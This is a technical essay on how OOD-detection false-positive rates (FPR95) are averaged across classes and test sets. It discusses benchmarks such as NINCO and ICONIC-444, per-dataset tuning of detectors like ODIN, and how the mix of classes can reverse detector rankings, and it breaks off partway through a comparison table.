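Each set's rate is the same under both definitions because ID and OOD scores have equal spreads, so a reader could not tell from these rates and their mean which definition the author had used. The rate on the pooled sets does differ between the definitions. With ID as positive, pooling does not change the threshold, and since the sets are equally large, the pooled rate equals the mean.

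When OOD is the positive class, the detector needs one threshold that catches 95% of the pooled OOD inputs. Almost any reasonable threshold catches the whole easy set, so the detector can miss 10% of the hard set and still reach 95% overall. The 90th percentile of the hard scores is $-1 + 1.282 = 0.282$, and 61.1% of ID inputs score below it.

No single threshold gives this detector both a 95% catch rate and the mean false-positive rate of 37.5%. At a threshold of about −0.32, it would reject 37.5% of ID inputs, but it would catch only 75% of the hard set and 88% of the OOD inputs overall. Catching at least 95% of each set requires the threshold for the hard set, at which the detector rejects 74.1% of ID inputs. In general, if one threshold must catch at least 95% of every class, its false-positive rate is the highest of the per-class rates, because the strictest per-class threshold has to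 apply to all inputs.

The mix of OOD inputs also affects the rate differently under the two definitions. The next table uses the same scores but varies the easy set's share of the pool.

| Easy share of OOD inputs | Pooled FPR, ID as positive | Pooled FPR, OOD as positive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 17% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 61% |
| 10% | 67% | 72% |

The middle column is a weighted average of 0.9% and 74.1%, so it can be recomputed for a new mix from the two published rates. The last column requires a new threshold for every mix. In the first row of that column, the detector reaches 95% overall by catching nearly all the easy inputs and only 51% of the hard ones.

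A class that makes up less than 5% of the OOD images can drop out of such a pooled figure entirely, because the detector could accept every image in it and still catch 95% of the pool. An average NINCO class is 1.6% of that dataset, so three of them would fit inside the 5% that the detector may miss. These would tend to be the classes that look most like ID, because the highest-scoring OOD images are the ones left out. Pooling NINCO with OOD as positive could therefore exclude the donuts and fur seals that make the dataset hard. Under the other definition, with ID as positive, accepting every image in an average class adds 1.6 points to the pooled rate.

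AUROC does not have this complication, because the AUROC of a pooled set is always the average of the per-class values, weighted by class size. In the two-set example, the AUROC is 99.8% on the easy set and 76.0% on the hard set. The mean and the pooled AUROC are both 87.9%, whichever class is positive.

### Averaging over single images in segmentation

In segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, and the detector has to find the pixels that belong to a foreign object, such as a sofa on a motorway. TorchUncertainty's *SegmentationFPR95* computes FPR95 separately on the pixels of each of $B$ test images and averages the results:

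$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\text{FPR95}_b$$

The segmentation mode in pytorch-ood averages over images, which the library's documentation calls the convention in this field. The classification mode pools every value it receives, which the documentation warns can take a lot of memory and compute when the values are pixels.

In segmentation, treating ID as the positive class does not make the mixture interpretation valid. The derivation assumed that all test classes share one set of ID inputs, but each image has its own ID pixels and so gets its own threshold, whichever class is positive.

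The gap between the image average and the pooled rate can be large. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that in a sunny picture the ID pixels have mean 0 and the foreign object −4. Fog lowers everything in a second picture by 4, to −4 and −8, and the two pictures have equally many pixels of each kind. FPR95 is 0.9% within each picture. But the ID pixels in fog have the same scores as the object in the sun, so a single threshold for both pictures gives an FPR95 of 45%, whichever class is positive. The image average measures how well the detector ranks pixels within a picture, which may be what a researcher wants to compare. For a car that has to use one threshold in all weather, the relevant rate is 45%.

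Averaging over images also gives a distant object of 200 pixels the same weight as a nearby one of 20,000. This can be an advantage, because large objects would dominate a pooled rate with ID as positive. However, the code in pytorch-ood raises an error for an image that lacks either ID or OOD pixels, so a user of its segmentation mode has to leave out every image without a foreign object. For a car, those would be most of the images, and the average would exclude any false alarms in them.

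### What equal weights assume about deployment

Return to classification with ID as positive. If class $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the foreign inputs that a system actually receives, its false-positive rate in use is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{use}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\text{FPR}_k$$

provided that the inputs within each class resemble the test images. The mean FPR sets every $w_k$ to $1/K$. The pooled FPR sets them to the shares in the test collection, which usually depend on how many pictures somebody could find and check. Neither choice is an estimate of what a camera will see.

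Of NINCO's 64 classes, 35 come from Species, a dataset of photographs from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, and Bitterwolf and colleagues took another two from iNaturalist directly. Seven are dishes from a food dataset, and four come from a dataset of objects in nursing homes. A mean that weights these classes equally describes a system for which 58% of foreign inputs are wildlife and other organisms, which might suit an app for hikers. In a bakery, donuts might be a tenth of the foreign inputs. The best detector accepts 84% of them, so they would add 8.4 points to its false-positive rate, compared with 1.3 in the NINCO mean.

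The weights in the mean over classes also depend on how finely the collectors divided the images into classes. If they had split one hard species into two subspecies with the same rate, its weight would nearly double even though the images were the same. Splitting a class does not affect a pooled rate, but adding a thousand photographs of an existing class changes the pooled weights. The same addition leaves the mean over classes unchanged, apart from sampling error.

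Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge the arbitrariness. They aimed for classes that were challenging, diverse and free of ID objects, because there is no way to sample at random from all the concepts that might turn up. They doubt that a "true" distribution of foreign inputs can usually be modelled, or even that it always exists, but they still recommend the mean as an overview of a detector's performance. The mean is defensible as a convention because equal weights are easy to state and reproduce, and an author cannot adjust them to favour a new method. If the inputs a system encounters all belong to the tested classes, its rate in use will lie between the lowest and highest per-class rates, whatever the mix of classes.

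Equal weighting also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of single-colour images, for which an FPR of 20% might be very bad but would hardly affect a mean. As a 65th class in NINCO, such images would contribute 0.3 percentage points to the mean. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore leave their synthetic test images out of the average and judge them on a pass-or-fail basis.

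### Tuning a detector separately for each test set

Even with ID as positive, the mean describes one detector only if the detector stays the same across datasets. ODIN changed between datasets because Liang and colleagues tuned its two parameters separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 held-out images each time. They tried ten values for the constant that divides the logits and 21 sizes for the change to each image, chose the combination with the lowest FPR at 95% TPR, and evaluated it on the remaining images.

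The evaluation is fair for each dataset on its own, since no image was used for both tuning and testing. But it assumes that the user already has 1,000 examples of the OOD inputs that will arrive later. Because the parameters also change the ID scores, the procedure can produce seven detectors for seven OOD datasets, each with its own threshold.

Liang and colleagues list the results by dataset and give no average. For their DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, the seven rates average 4.4% for ODIN and 31.6% for MSP. These averages are not directly comparable because ODIN may have been tuned separately for each dataset, which would make its 4.4% an average over seven different detectors. MSP has nothing to tune, so its 31.6% is the average for a single detector tested on all seven datasets.

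Such an average can only flatter a method. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters. Choosing the best $\theta$ for each set can never give a higher mean than choosing one $\theta$ for all of them:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_{\theta}\,\text{FPR}_k(\theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{FPR}_k(\theta)$$

Suppose one setting gives false-positive rates of 5% and 60% on two test sets, and another gives 40% and 30%. Tuning for each set separately gives 5% and 30%, a mean of 17.5%. The best single setting has a mean of 32.5%.

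How much separate tuning matters for ODIN is disputed. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning appears to be unimportant, in which case one setting would have done almost as well on every test set. A later comparison, in the supplement to *RankOOD*, uses OpenOOD's common validation data. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ODIN does worse than MSP there on both the near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Its near-OOD FPR95 is 76.19%, compared with 48.17% for MSP, and its near-OOD AUROC is 82.87%, compared with 88.03%. But the classifier and test sets differ from those in the ODIN paper, so it is unknown how much of the reversal is due to the loss of separate tuning.

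Hendrycks and colleagues found the same difficulty with a method that trains a classifier together with an image generator, whose outputs serve as artificial outliers. Its inventors had trained and tuned a new network for each OOD test set. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and tested one network on every test set. The average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was then 37.3%, worse than the 32.3% of plain MSP, and on CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equal. The default settings may not have suited the method, but the result at least shows that its advantage may not hold when a single detector is used for all test sets. For Outlier Exposure itself, they chose the settings on separate validation data, mostly noise and distorted ID images, and warned that their results were not directly comparable with those of methods tuned to each test set.

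Zhang and colleagues later built this separation into their benchmark. It supplies OOD validation images for tuning, drawn from classes that do not occur in the test sets. For the two CIFAR datasets, these are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Other Tiny ImageNet classes form one of the near-OOD test sets, so tuning could still favour that source somewhat. But it produces one setting for all six test sets, so when ID is the positive class, the mean false-positive rate over them again describes a single detector.

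Picking the best method for each test set has the same effect as picking the best parameters. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares benchmarks on one strong classifier by showing the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 detectors achieves on each. This lowest rate is 3.8 times as high on the paper's own images as on NINCO. The comparison is sound evidence of difficulty, because the gap remains even with the best detector for each benchmark. The paper does not average these rates across benchmarks, and a user could reach such an average only by switching detectors to suit the out-of-distribution inputs.

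### How averages became the headline

Liang and colleagues' main table lists 28 pairs of rates, one for each combination of classifier, ID dataset and OOD dataset. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues tested on about twice as many OOD sets as most earlier papers, with eight or nine for each image classifier and ten for each text classifier. Their main tables for these experiments give only the averages, with the individual results in an appendix. For a scene classifier trained on Places365, the main table reports that Outlier Exposure lowered the average FPR95 from 63.5% to 28.2%. OOD is the positive class, so these are the percentages of ID scenes wrongly rejected as OOD. The appendix breaks these averages down as follows.

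| OOD test set | MSP, % | With Outlier Exposure, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Rademacher noise (every value −1 or 1) | 60.4 | 13.5 |
| Blobs (computer-generated shapes) | 73.7 | 0.1 |
| Icons and emojis | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 84.1 | 49.9 |
| House numbers | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | 86.3 | 65.3 |
| Places69 (other kinds of scene) | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Mean | 63.5 | 28.2 |

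Places69 contains 69 kinds of scene missing from the training classes, so of the eight test sets it is the closest to what a scene classifier might plausibly be given by mistake. Outlier Exposure made no difference on this set. To catch 95% of these scenes, the detector has to reject 87.5% of familiar ones, and a user who wants to catch 95% of every set with one threshold has to accept that rejection rate throughout. The 28.2% mean also depends a good deal on the choice of sets, three of which are synthetic patterns. Without those three, the mean would be 40.5%.

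The paper reports all of this, and the improvement on the other seven sets was large. But a reader who stops at the summary table would not learn about the result on Places69. For another kind of model, one that estimates how probable an image is, the paper gives the individual results beside the mean in the main text.

Denipitiyage and colleagues follow the same layout. Their main tables give near-OOD and far-OOD averages "for brevity", and the supplement gives results for the individual datasets. The abstract states that *RankOOD* reduces FPR95 by 4.3% on the near-OOD benchmark for ImageNet-200. This is a relative reduction. The mean over two datasets falls from 52.30% with Outlier Exposure to 50.05%, a difference of 2.25 percentage points. According to the supplement, the gain is 4.0 points on SSB-hard and 0.5 points on NINCO. The NINCO gain is smaller than the standard deviation of either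 method's result on that dataset over three training runs, which is about one point, so most of the evidence for the 4.3% reduction comes from SSB-hard.

The supplement also contains results that the averages in the main text could not show. The main tables omit two older detectors, MDSEns and Gram, because neither was among the top five in any setting. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, and Gram uses correlations between features. With CIFAR-100 as ID, their far-OOD averages are close.

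| FPR95, % | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Textures | Places365 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 2.8 | 82.6 | 84.9 | 96.6 | 66.7 |
| Gram | 53.5 | 20.1 | 89.5 | 94.7 | 64.4 |

Neither mean is within ten points of any rate in its row. MDSEns is almost perfect on handwritten digits and poor on everything else, while Gram does well only on house numbers. A user who expected one of these two kinds of input would have a clear reason to choose one detector over the other, but could not see it from the averages of 66.7% and 64.4%.

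## Easy and hard test classes behind one mean

An average over the classes of one dataset can mislead just as an average over several datasets can. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues published FPR95 for all 64 classes, using eleven detectors on each of two classifiers. The detector with the lowest mean FPR, 27.5%, has per-class rates from 0% to 98%.

### How Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO

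The name stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Bitterwolf and colleagues started from base classes, each containing all the images under one label in some collection. Besides the wildlife, dishes and nursing-home objects already mentioned, they used three kinds of scene, four kinds of object from the older dataset Caltech-101, and eight classes they gathered from Flickr and other websites. The last base class, bagpipes, came from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K.

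Bitterwolf and colleagues first decided whether a base class could count as OOD. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and a class can have several keywords with slightly different meanings. The orangutan class, for example, includes both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", but the Latin name covers only the Bornean species. The researchers required an OOD class to match none of the keywords, which excluded Sumatran orangutans because they match "orangutan". Northern elephant seals would be allowed because they lack the ears that sea lions have.

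Then they looked at every image and removed it if any part of an ID object was visible or if they could not tell. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they displayed a ViT's top five predictions next to each image. They also removed images that did not show the OOD object itself, such as photographs of animal tracks. They thought an automatic filter would not have worked because it would need to already solve the problem the dataset is meant to pose. The 5,879 remaining images are spread fairly evenly across the classes. Most classes have close to 100 images, the smallest (Horse Hoof clams) has 31, and the largest (two-toed amphiuma, a salamander) has 176.

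### The spread behind 27.5%

The detector with the lowest mean uses the Mahalanobis distance on a ViT that was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on ImageNet-1K. Its 64 rates fall into these groups:

| FPR95 | Classes | Average within the group | Points contributed to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 3.2% | 1.5 |
| 10% to 50% | 18 | 24.7% | 6.9 |
| Above 50% | 17 | 71.8% | 19.1 |
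| All | 64 | 27.5% | 27.5 |

About a quarter of the classes account for more than two thirds of the mean. The median class has a false-positive rate of 14.8%, and the standard deviation across classes is 29 points, which is larger than the mean of 27.5%. Only five classes are within five points of the mean: field roads, sky, bottlenose dolphins, dreamfish, and the mbira, an African thumb piano.

The detector rejects every image in seven classes. Six of them are plants, including yellow trumpets and sweet peas, and the seventh is the gramophone. But it accepts 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, 91% of those of cat-faced spiders and 84% of those of donuts.

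The mean therefore depends heavily on how many easy classes the collectors happened to include. With the same detector and threshold, it would be 30.8% without the seven classes at 0%, and 47.6% without all 29 classes below 10%.

Part of the spread comes from the metric. If ID scores and the scores of each test class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the earlier formula gives a class a rate of $\Phi(1.645 - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the ID mean minus the class's mean:

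| $\Delta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 95% | 74% | 36% | 9% | 1% |

A class has a rate between 10% and 50% only if $\Delta$ is between about 1.6 and 2.9. Outside this fairly narrow band, the rate quickly approaches 0% or 100%. If the classes' mean scores are spread over several standard deviations, many rates will be close to 0% or well above 50%, and few will be near the average.

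### What makes a class hard

Most of the hardest test classes each look like a particular training class. For eight of the ten classes with the highest false-positive rates, Bitterwolf and colleagues name the ImageNet class that classifiers most often confuse each one with.

| OOD class | Usual confusion | FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 97.8 |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91.0 |
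| Donuts | bagel | 84.0 |
| Glass of milk | eggnog | 82.0 |
| Marbled newt | common newt | 82.0 |
| Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo | indri | 79.0 |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73.0 |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 68.7 |

The other two in the top ten are high heels and the two-toed amphiuma. The resemblance is visual and need not reflect a biological relationship. An indri is a lemur and a tree-kangaroo is a marsupial, but both are furry animals that sit in trees. Resembling one ImageNet class is enough to give an image a small Mahalanobis distance, even if it is nothing like the other 999. The plants have much lower rates. ImageNet-1K has very few plant classes, and eight of the plants in NINCO have rates between 0% and 9%.

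A second cause is that training may never have required the classifier to learn the difference. To recognise a bagel among 1,000 classes, it has to distinguish bagels from pretzels and French loaves, but not from donuts, which are not one of the classes. Ignoring glaze and sprinkles therefore doesn't raise its training loss. Features that would separate donuts from bagels may be weak or missing as a result, and a detector that uses the classifier's features cannot recover them.

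The fur seal images contain enough information to distinguish fur seals from sea lions, and a model can learn to use it, at least with suitable labels. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labels 92% of these images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

However, the detector's own ViT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the detector still accepts nearly all the fur seals. Perhaps the later training on ImageNet-1K, where the distinction doesn't help, erased it from the features. Or perhaps the features still contain it, but it is too small a part of the total distance to put a fur seal below the threshold. The published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps more with the NINCO classes that also occur there, and noticed no substantial difference. For instance,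 donuts and French fries both occur there, but the detector accepts 84% of the donuts and 3% of the fries.

Comparing two classifiers helps tell the causes apart. If a class is hard because it resembles a training class, it should be hard for other networks too. Of the 17 classes above 50% on the ViT, 16 are also above 50% when the same formula runs on a pretrained ConvNeXt. The exception, high heels, is at 48.5%.

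The easy classes transfer much less well. Ten of the 29 classes with false-positive rates below 10% on the ViT have rates above 50% on the ConvNeXt, including long-tailed silverfish (8% and 92%), shuttlecocks (7.5% and 84%) and gramophones (0% and 87.5%). Gramophones don't obviously resemble any training class, and MSP on the same ConvNeXt rejects all of them, so the failure must come from how the Mahalanobis distance behaves in that network's feature space. Donuts and fur seals can fairly be called hard classes, but for many other classes the label makes sense only for a named detector and classifier.

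### Hard for people and hard for detectors

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the fur seal and the cat-faced spider arguably hard for people too. Donuts, spaghetti bolognese and chicken quesadillas are more obvious to a person, yet the detector accepts between 69% and 84% of them. They did not measure how often people make these mistakes, so the comparison with people is a judgement.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to people, because they must judge whether an image shows anything from a list of 1,000 classes, and someone who recognizes what is in the picture may not know whether it is on the list. Even the people who built NINCO needed a classifier's guesses to remind them of the list, and reference works to settle difficult cases. A person who accepts a fur seal as a sea lion probably lacks zoological knowledge, while someone would have to be looking very carelessly to accept a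 donut as a bagel.

Conversely, some distinctions that are difficult for people are manageable for a network. *ICONIC-444* includes a task with 12 varieties of wheat. Its creators could not tell the varieties apart by eye and relied on the growers' quality controls for the labels, but ResNet-18, a small network, classifies them with 94.7% accuracy. This shows that how hard a distinction is for people is a poor guide to what a network can learn from images. It does not show that a detector would flag a thirteenth variety, because the task is classification among known classes, not OOD detection.

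A test class that is easy for people but hard for the detector is likely to surprise the detector's users, and failures on it would be the most embarrassing in a product. A class that is also hard for people may reveal a limit that a buyer would forgive.

### How easy test sets move a mean

If a benchmark has $K$ test sets and an author adds $j$ more that a detector solves perfectly, the detector's mean FPR is multiplied by $K/(K+j)$. Adding two such sets to five cuts the mean by 29%, though the detector is no better on the first five. If two detectors both solve the new sets, the gap between their means shrinks by the same factor. The gap can grow only if one detector solves the new sets and the other does not.

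Both cases occur in the results of Liang and colleagues, who compared ODIN with MSP on five sets of natural images and two sets of random noise. Four of the natural-image sets came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object, and LSUN, which has 10 kinds of scene. Each source supplied one set made by cropping small patches from the images and one made by shrinking whole images. The fifth set came from iSUN, a smaller collection of scenes. The table gives FPR95 for a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, trained on either CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10.

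| FPR95, % | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, ODIN | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 74.0 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 21.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 66.6 | 43.9 | 38.9 | 23.4 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 82.2 | 56.5 | 35.0 | 17.6 |
| iSUN, shrunk | 82.7 | 57.3 | 40.6 | 21.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 79.2 | 55.9 | 45.6 | 25.5 |
| Uniform noise | 98.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
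| Mean, natural images | 76.9 | 50.6 | 39.0 | 21.9 |
| Mean, all seven | 83.2 | 36.3 | 28.1 | 15.7 |

With CIFAR-100 as ID, ODIN's advantage over MSP is 26 points on the natural images and 47 points on all seven sets. The two noise sets account for 28 of those 47 points. Including them lowers ODIN's mean false-positive rate and raises MSP's. With CIFAR-10 as ID, including the same noise sets reduces ODIN's advantage from 17 points to 12, because MSP already rejects nearly all of the noise.

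Whether a test set is easy depends on the detector and the training data. Noise is the easiest set for ODIN on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but for MSP it is the easiest on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on CIFAR-100, so its effect on the average can't be predicted from the noise images alone.

The effect is this large only for FPR95. On CIFAR-100, ODIN's advantage in mean AUROC is 11.4 points on the natural images and 12.3 on all seven sets, so including the noise hardly changes it. The noise images probably have MSP scores similar to one another, a little above the threshold but below most ID scores. A method that moves this whole cluster below the threshold can change FPR95 from 99% to 1%, with much less effect on AUROC.

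The improvement on noise still matters, because a broken sensor may well produce something like noise, and a detector that accepts 99% of it has a serious fault. For unfamiliar objects and scenes, though, the advantage is probably closer to 26 points than to 47. Even 26 may be too high, because Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each test set.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Averaging easy and hard test sets separately keeps low false-positive rates on the easy sets from hiding high rates on the hard ones. *RankOOD* reports one average for near-OOD sets and another for far-OOD sets, which resemble the training classes less closely.

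The labels normally apply to whole datasets, but a dataset can contain classes of both kinds. Zhang and colleagues count all of NINCO as near-OOD, yet the best detector has a false-positive rate below 10% on 45% of NINCO's classes. Yellow trumpets, for example, count as near-OOD only because they are in the same dataset as fur seals and donuts.

Researchers have measured closeness in several ways instead of relying on intuition. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of the SSB-hard set, selects hard and easy classes by their distance from the training classes in WordNet's tree of concepts. This distance depends only on meaning, so the tree-kangaroo would be far from the indri even if the two look alike in photographs.

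Liang and colleagues measured distance from the images themselves. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar images are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two. For images $v, v'$ from one dataset and $w, w'$ from the other, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') + \mathbb{E}\,k(w,w') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(v,w), \qquad k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

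where $k$ is close to 1 for nearly identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two datasets have the same distribution, the three terms cancel.

The table above lists the five natural-image sets in order of distance from CIFAR-100, farthest first. ODIN's rates on CIFAR-100 rise almost steadily down the list, from 39.6% to about 56%, which supports Liang and colleagues' conclusion that detection becomes harder as the test images become more similar to the CIFAR-100 images. MSP's rates follow the order only loosely.

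The order also shows that the way images are prepared matters, as well as their content. The two cropped sets are the farthest from CIFAR-100, and the shrunk sets are closer, even where the underlying pictures are the same. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because a crop shows only local detail, while a shrunk picture keeps an overall composition like that of a CIFAR image. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN accepts 17% of the cropped Tiny ImageNet images and 44% of the shrunk ones, so a rate reported "on Tiny ImageNet" is ambiguous unless the reader knows how the images were prepared.

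Far-OOD inputs can also be hard to detect. Random noise shares no objects or scenes with CIFAR-100, but MSP accepts almost all of it as in-distribution. A far-OOD input is easy to detect only if the detector's score responds to the features that distinguish it from the training data.

### Severity levels based on a model's own confidence

A more direct approach is to let the model decide which classes are hard. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, start from a large pool of candidate classes, such as those in ImageNet-21K that are not in ImageNet-1K. They divide the images of each class $c$ into two groups and use the first group, $E_c$, to estimate how severe the class is:

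$$\text{severity}(c) = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{x \in E_c} \kappa(x)$$

Here $\kappa(x)$ is the model's confidence on image $x$, for example its top softmax probability. A class is severe if its images receive high confidence on average. The classes are then ranked by severity to form eleven levels, from 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). Performance at level 5 describes the model on OOD classes of median difficulty.

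The test uses only the second group of images. Without this separation, a class that looked hard because it happened to include a few unusually hard images would be tested on those same images, and the hard levels would seem harder than they are.

The levels prevent dilution, because no one can add hundreds of easy classes to a report on level 10 without changing the level's definition. But they still depend on the pool, and adding many easy classes to it would make both the median class and level 5 easier.

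The levels are also specific to each model and confidence score. At level 5, two models may be tested on entirely different classes, each chosen to be of median difficulty for that model. Galil and colleagues argue that the framework can still compare models, and it does measure how well each one handles its own typical and worst cases. It does not show which model accepts fewer examples of a particular class, such as donuts.

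Classes with the same average confidence can also have different false-positive rates. With a threshold of 0.6, a class whose images all score 0.5 has a rate of 0%, while a class with half its images at 0.9 and half at 0.1 has the same average but a rate of 50%. A class that actually shows ID objects would tend to receive high confidence, so labelling mistakes are likely to be concentrated in the highest levels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many such mistakes in this benchmark.

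### Designed levels in ICONIC-444

*ICONIC-444* defines its levels by where the images come from. Its 444 classes are small objects, 387 kinds of food and 57 kinds of non-food, photographed as they fell through a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. Each image shows a different physical object against the same blue background. This setup keeps stray objects out of the background, and lighting and composition differ far less than they do between ordinary photo collections.

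The benchmark has four tasks, with 7 classes of almond, 12 of wheat, 29 of seeds and kernels, or 324 of food in general as ID. Each task has the same four levels of OOD data:

- **Near:** food that is not among the task's ID classes.
- **Far:** non-food objects from the same machine, such as glass and stones.
- **Extreme:** photographs from four public datasets, including ImageNet and Places365.
- **Synthetic:** 25 kinds of artificial image that imitate faults such as camera failure and corrupted data.

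The near level differs greatly between tasks. For almonds, it contains 380 classes, ranging from other nuts to spices and sweets, and many are plainly not almonds. For general food, only 63 classes are left. These are mostly damaged or substandard versions of the food in the ID classes, and the difference may be a drilled hole or a spot of paint.

The researchers tested 22 detectors, all of which work with an already trained classifier. The next table gives results for seven of them, averaged over the four tasks, two network architectures and three training runs. ATS adjusts the softmax temperature for each image based on the network's intermediate layers. The last row gives each column's median across all 22 detectors.

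| FPR95, % | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic | Mean of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 26.9 |
| KNN | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| ATS | 66.3 | 48.9 | 0.8 | 13.1 | 32.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 32.3 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 62.3 |
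| Median of all 22 | 60.2 | 48.1 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 52.5 |

The paper describes these rates as the share of OOD images accepted, but its code extends OpenOOD, so it is uncertain which convention they follow, as it is for the *RankOOD* figures.

All 22 detectors have a higher false-positive rate on the near level than on the far level, as the design intended. But nine of them, including Energy, have a higher rate on the extreme level than on the far level, and the median rate is nearly the same on both. An almond classifier can evidently be more confident on a landscape photograph than on a piece of glass.

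Detectors that use internal features generally do better, and several improve steadily from near to extreme test classes. *ICONIC-444* attributes their advantage partly to its uniform images, which seem to produce more orderly feature spaces than varied photographs. The ranking may therefore not hold on a benchmark such as ImageNet.

ATS and Mahalanobis both have a mean false-positive rate of 32.3% across the four levels, but on the near level ATS accepts 66% of out-of-distribution images and Mahalanobis 48%. ATS makes up the difference by accepting far fewer landscapes, textures and artificial images. A company that sorts food would mostly encounter other food and small foreign objects, so it should prefer Mahalanobis to ATS.

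The mean for Gram, the best detector at every level, also doesn't represent any single level. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, Gram accepts 36% of the near images, 20% of the far ones, and none of the extreme ones. Requiring the threshold to accept 99% of ID images widens the gap between easy and hard data, because the false-positive rate rises to 55% on the near level and 37% on the far level but stays at 0% on the extreme level.

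Difficulty varies widely even among classes at the same level. On the almond task with a ResNet-18, Gram's false-positive rate is 93.4% for rye flakes and 79.4% for blanched peanuts, both near-OOD. People might confuse these with almond products too, since the colours or textures are similar. But Gram also accepts 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which are far-OOD and which a person could easily tell from almonds. The rate for one class of glass shards, also far-OOD, is 31.6%, and they are usually confused with almond shell. *ICONIC-444* suggests that the detector responds to overall shape as well as texture, so an object of another material can be accepted if its outline is similar.

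## How per-class results change the ranking of detectors

The ranking of detectors by mean FPR may change with the mix of test classes. Whether two particular detectors can swap places depends on their per-class rates.

### When a ranking holds for every mix

Let detectors A and B have false-positive rates $a_k$ and $b_k$ on class $k$, and let class $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the foreign inputs. With ID as the positive class, the difference between their overall rates is

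$$\text{FPR}_B - \text{FPR}_A = \sum_k w_k\,(b_k - a_k)$$

If A is at least as good as B on every class, no term in the sum is negative. A then ranks at least as high as B under any weights, and strictly higher if any class where it is strictly better has nonzero weight. This relation is called dominance. If B is better on even one class, B ranks higher when all inputs come from that class. So unless one detector dominates the other, some mix of classes reverses their order.

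Suppose detector A accepts 2% of the inputs from easy classes and 80% of those from hard ones, while detector B accepts 20% and 68%. If hard classes make up a share $w$ of the out-of-distribution inputs, the overall false-positive rates in per cent are $2 + 78w$ for A and $20 + 48w$ for B, which are equal at $w = 0.6$. On a test set with equal numbers of easy and hard classes, the mean is 41% for A and 44% for B. With three easy classes for every seven hard ones, it is 56.6% for A and 53.6% for B, so B looks better.

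The crossing point, or reversal weight, has a simple formula. If A leads by $L_A$ points on one group of classes and B leads by $L_B$ points on the rest, B is ahead overall once its group has more than this share of the weight:

$$w^{*} = \frac{L_A}{L_A + L_B}$$

In the example, A leads by 18 points on the easy classes and B leads by 12 on the hard ones, so $w^{*} = 18/30 = 0.6$.

A user rarely knows the mix exactly but may not need to. Someone confident that hard classes make up less than half of the foreign inputs can choose A, because A does better on every mix in that range. Someone with no idea of the mix might prefer B, whose worst rate is 68%, compared with 80% for A.

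The reversal weight can be very small. On the pretrained ConvNeXt that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, ViM has a mean FPR of 41.5% on NINCO, compared with 44.2% for a detector that uses the cosine similarity between an image's features and the closest class mean. But on this network ViM accepts every plain black, white or grey test image, and the cosine detector accepts none. The gap is 2.7 points on NINCO and 100 points on the plain images, so the reversal weight is 2.6%. If a covered or broken camera produced more than that share of the foreign inputs, and the rest resembled NINCO, the cosine detector would be the better choice.

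### Two detectors with almost the same mean

On the same ConvNeXt, MaxLogit has a mean FPR of 41.1% on NINCO, slightly below ViM's 41.5%. But ViM has the lower FPR on at least 33 of the 64 classes, and MaxLogit on 28. MaxLogit still has the lower mean because its advantage averages 26 points on the classes where it is better, while ViM's averages just under 20 points.

| FPR95 on ConvNeXt, % | MaxLogit | ViM |
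|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed silverfish | 17.0 | 94.0 |
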